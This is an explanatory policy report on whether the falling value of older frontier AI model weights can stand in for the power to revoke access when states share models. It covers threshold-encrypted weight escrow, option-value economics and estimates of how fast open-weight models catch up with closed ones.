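# Depreciation of frontier AI model weights as a partial substitute for revocable access

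## What makes released model weights impossible to take back?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy, the necessary software and suitable chips can run the model for as long as the hardware lasts, and nobody can take the copy back. This complicates any plan for states that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, to share them with states that do not. The supplier, meaning the state or group that developed the weights, would like revocability, the power to end someone's use of a model after granting it, while the recipient, the state or group promised access, would like a model that nobody can switch off. Because a fixed set of weights loses value as better models appear, a process called depreciation, one possible compromise is for the supplier to hand over its older weights permanently and keep only the newest ones locked.

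### What it takes to run a model

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training is the search for weights that make those probabilities good. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, expect single training runs for large frontier models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Making another copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact.

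Anyone who holds the weights still needs the means to run them. Moonshot recommends linking at least sixty-four accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3, and those need electricity, cooling, software and skilled staff. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient" for a state that wants its own fallback. They estimate that a domestic facility for running models, large enough for government and critical infrastructure, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

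A supplier still has some leverage after it has given its weights away. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and either could refuse to sell the next shipment of chips. A refusal would take effect slowly, because ordinary chips that a recipient has already installed keep running whatever their owner has loaded on them.

### Hosted access and possession

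Most people who use a frontier model have hosted access rather than the weights themselves. The model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an application or an API, a channel through which other software sends requests. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse a request, change the model or close the account. For example, Anthropic required thirty days' retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards and shut them down, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Someone who has the weights can run the model without a provider, so nobody else sees the requests. The holder can also train the safeguards out, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

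Proposals for sharing AI between states include both hosted access and transfer of the weights. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI (chips, data, skills), access to finished systems, and a cut of the profits. Access can mean an application, an API or the weights themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to give access to states that take part in a joint project. Users could call the frontier model directly through an API, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run a national service. With a national service, citizens would still have hosted access, but through a host in their own country.

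Permanent transfer makes it harder to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, which the same literature also aims to do. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes non-proliferation of these capabilities one of its three pillars, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. A supplier can pursue all three while it hosts the model, but after handing over the weights it has to trust the recipient to prevent proliferation.

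### The fear of being cut off

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day. The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the problem too minor to justify a recall. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Mythos came back first, for more than a hundred companies and federal agencies in the United States. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and customers regained access the next day.

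The outage lasted only eighteen days, but the way it came about alarmed other governments. The US government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, and most customers had no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the same lesson for allied users generally. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June 2026 is a single case and may prove an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a measure that has worked once.

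An international agreement can make the exposure worse, because joining may require the recipient to give up its own alternative. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Countries outside the project qualify as "in good standing" only if they stop training frontier models. In return they get benefits that include cheap but restricted API access. If the project's members vote that a country has lost its standing, it is cut off from all AI-related trade, and by then it may have no frontier programme to go back to. Dennis and colleagues describe the general danger that a frontier state could renege and leave a recipient more vulnerable than it was before the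 deal.

A stock of encrypted weights could meet this fear. The supplier encrypts each new model and places copies in the recipients' own data centres in advance. The recipients can't use the weights until someone decrypts them, so the supplier has given up nothing yet. If the hosted service stops or an agreed date arrives, decryption gives the recipients a working model without any further delivery from the supplier, though this depends on who holds the key.

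### Three keys out of five

If the supplier alone holds the key, it can refuse to use it, so recipients have only the supplier's promise that the stock will be usable. A recipient with sole control could decrypt on the first day. Threshold decryption is a compromise that requires a set number of key holders to cooperate. Suppose the five key holders are the supplier, two recipients, a neutral state and an international agency, and any three can decrypt. The supplier cannot block release alone, and the two recipients need another key holder to force it.

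The standard construction is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Treat the key as a number *S* and hide it in a quadratic curve,

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *ax* + *bx*²,

where *a* and *b* are random. Holder 1 receives the value *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(5). The key is the height of the curve at zero, which nobody receives. Take a toy case with *S* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders can work back to zero; for the first three the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders are stuck, because for every conceivable key some quadratic passes through their two points. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing whatever about the key. In some schemes the holders each apply their share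 to the encrypted data and never assemble the key at all, but the output is the same readable file.

While the weights stay encrypted, the holders can block access by refusing to cooperate. They can also replace their shares with points on a new curve that has the same *S*, which makes an old stolen share useless. If three of the five holders destroy their shares and keep no backup, the remaining two can never open the file.

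The five key holders control only whether the weights are decrypted. The decrypted file, or plaintext, is an ordinary set of numbers that no longer depends on the key. Whoever holds it can copy it to another building before the key holders agree on a response. If all five then destroy their shares of the key, every decrypted copy still runs. A new key protects only files encrypted with it afterwards. A promise to delete the weights also helps little, because inspectors who watch a government erase one drive cannot establish that no other drive holds a copy.

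### Could the weights stay locked while the model runs?

For now, a machine must decrypt a model's weights to run it. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data while it stays encrypted, would in principle remove this need. But in a paper on confidential inference (running a model while hiding its weights and its users' data from the other parties), Anthropic judges these techniques too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed.

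*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses tamper-resistant AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. A supplier could load a model onto such chips in a recipient's territory on terms the supplier could not retract. The recipient could then use the model with full privacy but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If the chips were instead configured to require an operating licence, other states would have a way to disable them. In theory, then, a supplier could grant irrevocable use of a model without giving the recipient a copy of the weights that it could extract and share.

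The paper design requires very secure hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and a single extraction would put the unencrypted weights at large again. They also doubt that chips alone could force a supplier to share. Such a rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party acting as an escrow agent, who holds the goods until the agreed conditions are met. A panel of threshold key holders is one attempt to fill that role without trusting any single party.

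### Forethought's shared weights

Forethought builds such a panel into its proposed project. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts to each founder, so that decryption requires two-thirds of them, or six. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, names Shamir's method in a footnote as one possibility, but doesn't specify whether the founders would hold pieces of the encrypted weights or shares of a key.

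The threshold is meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It stops any one member from using the model alone, but it does not guarantee supply to a recipient, because it gives no member a right to have the model later.

Forethought says little about later release. It lists when to release a model's weights among the project's major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any release. The cryptography would not give it the same veto. If each founder held one equal share, any six of the other eight could decrypt a copy they had in hand without American help, though doing so would breach the treaty. Forethought sets no age at which weights become available and no procedure for withdrawing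 them from a member once decrypted. The proposal includes kill switches accessible to the leadership of every founding member, but these act on the project's data centres and could not stop a copy running on other machines.

An agreement could fill the gap with a release delay, a fixed age at which the key holders must decrypt each vintage. A vintage is one set of weights, identified by the date it was finished or first deployed. If the delay is twelve months, the supplier permanently loses the power to revoke a vintage when it reaches that age, and the recipient gains a model that no later government can switch off. If rival models have matched the vintage by then, revoking it would deprive the recipient only of something it could get elsewhere. The claim to be tested is that a vintage loses its value within months, so a supplier gives up little by losing the power to revoke it.

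## How could falling value stand in for the power to revoke?

Written out in full, the argument that depreciation can stand in for revocability has six premises:

1. Once a recipient has decrypted the weights, nobody can take them back.
2. What this costs the supplier depends on things outside the file, such as rival models and defences, which change while the weights stay the same.
3. Those things change quickly compared with the time a friendly recipient takes to turn hostile.
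4. Once they have changed, the old model can do little extra harm.
5. The supplier can keep its newer models locked in the meantime.
6. The old model is still worth having.

If all six are true, release costs the supplier little and gives the recipient a useful fallback.

Few people dispute that release is irreversible. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors list irreversible spread among the difficulties of managing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. A transfer to one government initially gives fewer people access, but a single careless or disloyal employee could spread the weights just as widely.

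Weights do not wear out, so their value falls only because of outside changes, such as the release of better models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a model from 2024 performs no worse now than when it was new. They found that a frontier model's share of revenue on one marketplace halves within twelve weeks. But customers leaving for a better product does not show that the old one can do less harm.

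The third premise depends on how quickly a model loses value compared with how quickly political circumstances change. A model that becomes unremarkable in two years loses value quickly compared with an alliance that has lasted seventy, but slowly compared with a coalition government that may fall in the spring. Fast decay on average does not guarantee the fourth premise either, because ninety-five per cent of a model's dangerous uses could become harmless within a year while the rest stayed as dangerous as ever.

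Keeping the newer models locked involves more than guarding their files, because an old model may reveal something about how its successors work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, and that a good technique can carry over to several later generations of models. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that weights reveal a model's architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model about them. A supplier would need to check the training data for such documents before releasing any weights.

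The last premise is in tension with the others. The supplier loses least from release when the recipient could download an equally good model for free, but then the weights are worth little to the recipient. The bargain makes sense only if the supplier's loss falls faster than the recipient's gain. This can happen because the two sides value different things. The supplier worries about losing its lead and about harm that would not otherwise have happened. A recipient that wants a fallback cares about what the model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models. A model that can process a country's tax returns can still do so after a better one comes out. The weights may also remain valuable because the only equally good alternatives are hosted services that another foreign government could shut off, or open weights from a state the recipient distrusts.

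### What people who worry about theft have argued

Nobody seems to have published the full argument in one place, so it has to be pieced together, mostly from debates about stolen weights. These debates are relevant because a thief with a decrypted copy is as hard to cut off as a recipient with one.

In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, host Luisa Rodriguez asks whether stolen weights lose much of their value because the next generation of models will soon surpass them. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, replies that it depends on what the thief wants. Nevo accepts that the point is relevant when states compete to have the most capable models, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo is more worried about misuse and rejects the point altogether in that case,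 because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

Banerjee comes closest to making the economic half of the argument. He suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen frontier weights, but doubts they are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A thief could not easily make money by selling access, because the original developer has more hardware and could respond by releasing its best model. Banerjee makes two important exceptions. Someone could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. An unreleased model might also be very valuable if it speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use it to overtake its rivals.

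In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage says that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. He still expects that some weights will always be worth protecting very well, because they cost billions of dollars, contain traces of sensitive data or perform sensitive tasks, but he does not want every AI system protected this way. A supplier that delayed releasing its weights would also protect only some models, but it would choose them by age rather than by cost and sensitivity. Secrets that a model has absorbed from classified data do not stop being secret just because the model is a year old.

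Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a concept of depreciation, which they call shelf life. A technique's shelf life depends on how soon a better one replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it. Some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. However, they apply the idea to techniques, and describe stolen weights as a capability that a thief can use immediately. Other writing on theft leaves out depreciation. For example, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the sealed buildings and staff monitoring that a secret American project would need, but not how long stolen weights would remain valuable.

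These are mostly passing remarks. Banerjee dictated his post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, and none of the three (Banerjee, Nevo and Brundage) gives a measured rate of decline. They are also discussing the newest models. Under a release delay, a recipient would get an older model, which weakens Nevo's point about years of advantage but not the point about misuse.

### Three ways for a model to become less valuable

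Nevo gives different answers for competition and misuse because the two depend on different processes. Models become outdated through at least three processes: better models appear, equally capable models become freely available, and defences improve.

As better models arrive, a model loses positional value, the value it has from being better than what others have. This matters if the supplier fears that a recipient will overtake it in industry or military planning. Suppose the supplier launches a much stronger model and keeps it behind a guarded API. The previous model is now second best, but a criminal who wants an unguarded model would gain just as much from the old model's release as before, because the new one is no use to him.

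The criminal's gain depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other available tools. Marginal risk falls when equally capable models become freely available, even if no better model appears. For example, if every leading developer stopped training for two years and open-weight developers caught up, releasing the old frontier model would add almost no risk.

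*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model of release on the premise that withholding an AI model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task and on who is looking for it. A free model might be as good as the old one at finding flaws in software but much worse at carrying out a break-in. A state agency may be able to steal a comparable model or produce one by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), which an opportunist with a laptop usually can't do. A release can therefore add almost no risk from hostile states but substantial risk from small-time criminals.

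Harm can be high even when marginal risk is low. If anyone can already download a model that helps with fraud, one more such model makes little difference, but the fraud continues. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so several suppliers could each add only a little risk and together make a dangerous ability much easier to get.

Better defences work in another way, by reducing the harm that a fixed capability can do. If a model can find a dozen serious flaws in a widely used program, its weights are no longer much of a threat to that program once the maintainers have fixed those flaws and users have installed the updates. This does not require a new AI model. Equally, ten years of better and freer models would not protect a hospital scanner that nobody updates.

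Earlier work on whether to publish AI research already separates the last two processes. Commey reports that the factors Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe list include whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. A supplier needs to know both, and it can't infer either from sales of its old models, which mainly reflect the arrival of better products.

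### Putting a number on revocation

A small calculation, made for this report with assumed inputs, illustrates how much the speed of decay matters.

Suppose that on the day of decryption a hostile recipient could use the weights to do harm at a rate of *h* per year, beyond what it could do with other tools. As substitutes appear and defences improve, this rate decays exponentially, to *h*e⁻ᵈᵗ after *t* years. With *d* = 1.4, the rate halves about every six months and falls to a quarter within a year. Suppose also that the supplier discounts future harm at a rate *r* of 5 per cent a year. Decay and discounting both shrink later harm, so they can be combined into a single rate, *s* = *r* + *d*.

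Now let the recipient turn hostile at some time *T*, and let the supplier revoke access perfectly at that moment. It avoids all the harm from *T* onwards, which adds up to

(*h*/*s*) e⁻ˢᵀ.

Nobody knows *T* in advance. If a friendly recipient turns hostile at a constant rate *m*, the average value of e⁻ˢᵀ is *m*/(*s* + *m*), and the expected harm that revocation avoids is

*hm* / (*s*(*s* + *m*)).

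With *m* = 0.2, the recipient has about an 18 per cent chance of turning hostile in the first year and takes five years on average to do so. The table gives the value of perfect revocation under four assumptions about how the harm fades.

| How the harm fades | Value of revocation | Equivalent at the starting rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| It never fades | 16*h* | 16 years |
| All of it fades at 1.4 a year | 0.084*h* | 1 month |
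| 95% fades at 1.4 a year, 5% never fades | 0.88*h* | 10½ months |
| 95% fades at 1.4 a year, 5% fades at 0.5 a year | 0.10*h* | 5 weeks |

Complete decay at 1.4 a year makes revocation about 190 times less valuable than it would be with no decay. The gap is so large because decay cuts the total harm that a recipient could do if it were hostile from the start, from 20*h* to 0.69*h*, and also makes it likely that most of the danger will have gone by the time a recipient turns hostile.

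The third row weakens the argument, because the permanent 5 per cent of the harm accounts for about nine-tenths of the value of revocation. Even if only half a per cent of the harm were permanent, it would account for as much of that value as all the rest. But if the 5 per cent instead fades at 0.5 a year, halving every seventeen months or so, the total value falls back almost to where it was. Whether some of the harm is permanent therefore matters more than whether most of it fades in six months or nine.

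Commey derives an expression of the same form for a different quantity, the discounted time during which a group has access to a substitute while the developer withholds its model. Commey adds a separate term, counted once, for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. The permanent share of harm plays a similar role here.

The calculation overstates the value of revocation by assuming that the supplier notices hostility at once and cuts off all use. But it also leaves out two cases that would make revocation more valuable. A recipient might plan its betrayal for the day of decryption instead of drifting into hostility at a random time. Perfect revocation would then be worth 0.69*h* with full decay, or about 1.66*h* if 5 per cent of the harm were permanent. Thieves might also copy the weights from a recipient that remains friendly.

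It also leaves out leverage. A supplier that can switch off a model may never have to, because the threat is enough to influence the recipient. Suppliers benefit from this leverage, and it is the main reason recipients want an alternative to revocable access. Finally, *h* is an average. Steady, low-level fraud and a very small chance of a catastrophe could have the same *h*, but most governments would pay more to avoid the catastrophe.

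### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s, at first in work about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, had the same central finding: irreversibility gives a decision-maker an extra reason to wait when future benefits are uncertain and it may learn more about them. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that this result is secure for all-or-nothing choices. They argue that it also holds for most choices of degree, although other economists had found exceptions. Decrypting a single vintage is an all-or-nothing choice.

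*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of the theory, which has two periods. A landowner can develop a piece of land now, which commits it for both periods, or leave it alone and decide in the second period, after learning what development would be worth. Waiting lets the landowner pick the better option in every case, rather than settling today on whichever is better on average. Waiting can never do worse in the second period than settling the plan today, and the difference between the two is the option value, or quasi-option value.

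The same reasoning applies to a supplier deciding whether to decrypt a model this year or next. Suppose that keeping the model locked is worth 0, and that having released it is worth, from next year on, 10 if the recipient turns out to be trustworthy and −20 if not. If the probability that the recipient is trustworthy is 70 per cent, release is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, so a supplier that ignored the possibility of learning would release it now. But if the supplier will know next year which kind of recipient it has, it can wait and release the model only if the recipient is trustworthy, which is worth 7 on average. The option value of waiting is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, and the supplier should release now only if the benefits of the coming year alone are greater than that.

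Suppose the model is losing value, so the bad outcome will cause a loss of only 2 instead of 20. Releasing now is then worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 from next year on, while waiting is still worth 7, so the option value falls from 6 to 0.6. The release is still irreversible, but the supplier has much less to regret if it goes badly, and in this sense depreciation can stand in for the power to revoke.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends both on how far an action's effects would fade by themselves, as with depreciation, and on how far someone could actively undo them, as with revocation. The post adds that delay is better than acting now only if the decision-maker will be better informed later or the action will become more beneficial. A supplier that keeps a model locked for a year could gain in both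 ways. The OECD makes learning a necessary part of quasi-option value, so that value is zero if the supplier learns nothing during the year. The supplier would still gain from the delay if the model became less dangerous.

How much a supplier would learn by waiting depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher's result concerns information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning. A supplier can learn much of what it wants to know this way. Without releasing anything, it can watch open-weight developers catch up, maintainers fix their software and governments change. But some dangerous uses may come to light only after many people have worked with the model without its safeguards, so a supplier would not discover those by waiting.

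If the supplier can decide after twelve months, based on the latest news, whether to go ahead, it keeps its option value but the recipient has only a promise. Requiring the key holders to decrypt on a fixed date, whatever has happened, gives the recipient the assurance it wanted, but the supplier can no longer act on anything it has learned since signing. Its only protection is then the weights' loss of value, even when it most regrets the agreement.

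## How soon do other models match a frontier model?

How well that loss of value protects the supplier depends partly on the catch-up lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a model from another developer that matches it. For open-weight models, estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the lag. For one Chinese model released in April 2026, some tests gave a lag of two months and others gave eight.

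### From a score to a date

Most researchers start with a new open-weight model's score and find the earliest closed model (available only as a hosted service) that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337 on the index. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

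The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model available, and it was 93 days behind. The lag on the day an open-weight model is released is therefore a low point, and an average over several months will usually be longer.

A supplier wants to know how long its own model will stay unmatched, so it needs to measure the lag forward from that model's release. Raschka's figures give a partial answer for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. No closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, released 148 days after Fable 5, must have beaten it. Another open-weight model may have done so sooner, so 148 days is an upper limit. The Kimi release therefore gives a lag of two months when measured back to the first closed model at its level, but nearly five when measured forward from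 Fable 5, the last Anthropic flagship it had clearly overtaken. The forward lag for Fable 5.2, which led the closed models in December with a score of 368, can't be measured yet because no open-weight model has matched it.

### The main estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind since January 2023. The open-weight models reached the same score an average of 3.5 months later, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. At a given time, they scored 7 points lower on average.

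That average covers very different cases. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, took about fourteen months to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, and closed models regained the lead only when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points.

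A US government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI borrows its method from the theory of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's probability of success, *p*, follows

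log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − δ.

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

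Another analysis from 2026 measured the lag separately on seventeen benchmarks. It set thresholds on each one, usually at every five percentage points, and counted the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 usable measurements. The latest lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen.

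The evaluation organisation METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. This is consistent with Mozilla's other figures. It estimates that closed models' task lengths double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead should mean tasks 1.74 times as long, which is the ratio Mozilla gives. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and does not show the working. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases, so the fit may rest on few open-weight models. Mozilla's estimate is therefore only a rough cross-check on Epoch's four months.

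### One model, several lags

The effect of the choice of test is easiest to see by comparing results for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page by yaroslavvb, applies the look-back method to Artificial Analysis's main index, which is related to the one Raschka used. The table compares its results for two models, and Raschka's result for Kimi K3, with results from other tests. For each model, the last column shows the months since a closed model first beat its score in Epoch's September 2026 data.

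| Open-weight model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis indices | US government tests | Epoch index, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 2 months | 2.2 months | about 8 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | under 2 months, coding only | 3.4 months | about 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | none given | 3.1 months | no overall rating | 4.4 months |

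Part of the difference comes from whether developers could see the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics benchmark, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 90 against 96 per cent on a public set of graduate science questions. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language (44 against 78 per cent), and on a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen (46 against 79). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in a model from another Chinese company. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

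Epoch's explanation is that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. The public tests may also be too easy, since a mathematics test on which every model scores above 90 per cent cannot show much of a gap between the best ones. In either case, the private results are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

Private tests have their own biases, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can lower the scores. A few closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private questions. CAISI avoided the hosting problem for DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on cloud servers it controlled, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing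 the results. Its eight-month estimate therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's own comparison.

Even without these biases, a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in estimated dates, because the closed frontier advances in jumps. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind on Raschka's index. On Epoch's September scores, it falls between o1-mini and the stronger o1, which OpenAI released only 34 days before R1. The two indices may rate R1 similarly, but OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and nothing better until o1 in December.

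Distillation may also shorten the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Other developers can distill a model only if they can query it, so if a supplier kept a model entirely to itself, they might take longer to match it than the published lags suggest.

All these estimates also leave out finished but unreleased models, so they measure the lag behind the public frontier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a supplier finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the supplier's lead lasted seven. An agreement that dates a vintage from the end of training has to add the time before release to the published lag.

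### Why eight points became four months

Epoch's two results for early 2026 seem to contradict each other. The index's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), according to a trend that Epoch AI fitted to its September 2026 data. At that pace, a gap of 8 points should take

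8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

to close, but Epoch reported a lag of four.

Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. A model's score is uncertain because it depends on which test results are included. To estimate this uncertainty, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score for each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, even if it scores lower in all the others.

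When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at the trend rate.

The score gap and the dates give the same lag for Kimi K3, 4.4 months, if catching up means scoring at least as high. In the September data, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about 5.2 points below Fable 5, which was the best model when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, 133 days before the announcement, which is also 4.4 months.

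The looser rule is reasonable for some purposes. After an average of four months, nobody can be confident that the old closed model is still better than the best open one, and after six, the open one is ahead on the best estimate. A supplier that wants to be confident that a full substitute exists before it gives up control would need a stricter rule, such as requiring the open model to win in 95 per cent of the samples. The lag would then be perhaps eight months, if the uncertainty is about the same in both directions.

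### Is the gap closing?

Kimi K3 became the test case for this question in July 2026. Moonshot announced it on the 16th and released the weights on the 27th, according to TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though some headlines announced that America's lead had gone.

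The best case for a closing gap comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend line is misleading because each benchmark suits a particular period and stops being useful once models have mastered it. They therefore use different tests for each of three eras of language models: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). At the start of each era, one closed developer jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. By their measure, open-weight models have caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era.

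The account of how developers copy one another is convincing, and it fits the way the gap closed in the summer of 2024 and then reopened. The halving of catch-up time is less certain, because three eras provide only two comparisons and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. They also measure the time taken to match the first closed model of an era, which its own developer may have surpassed by the time anyone else matches it. A follower could match that model faster each time and still be just as far behind the current frontier.

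The blogger thezvi was sceptical in *On Kimi K3*, putting Kimi K3 at least four months behind the frontier and thinking six more likely. Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and he expected the model to do less well in practice than on tests. He attributed many of its gains to its size, the largest of any open-weight model so far, and argued that Moonshot could not soon repeat such an increase. He thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its base model, partly because of distillation, and cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the base model was about eight months behind.

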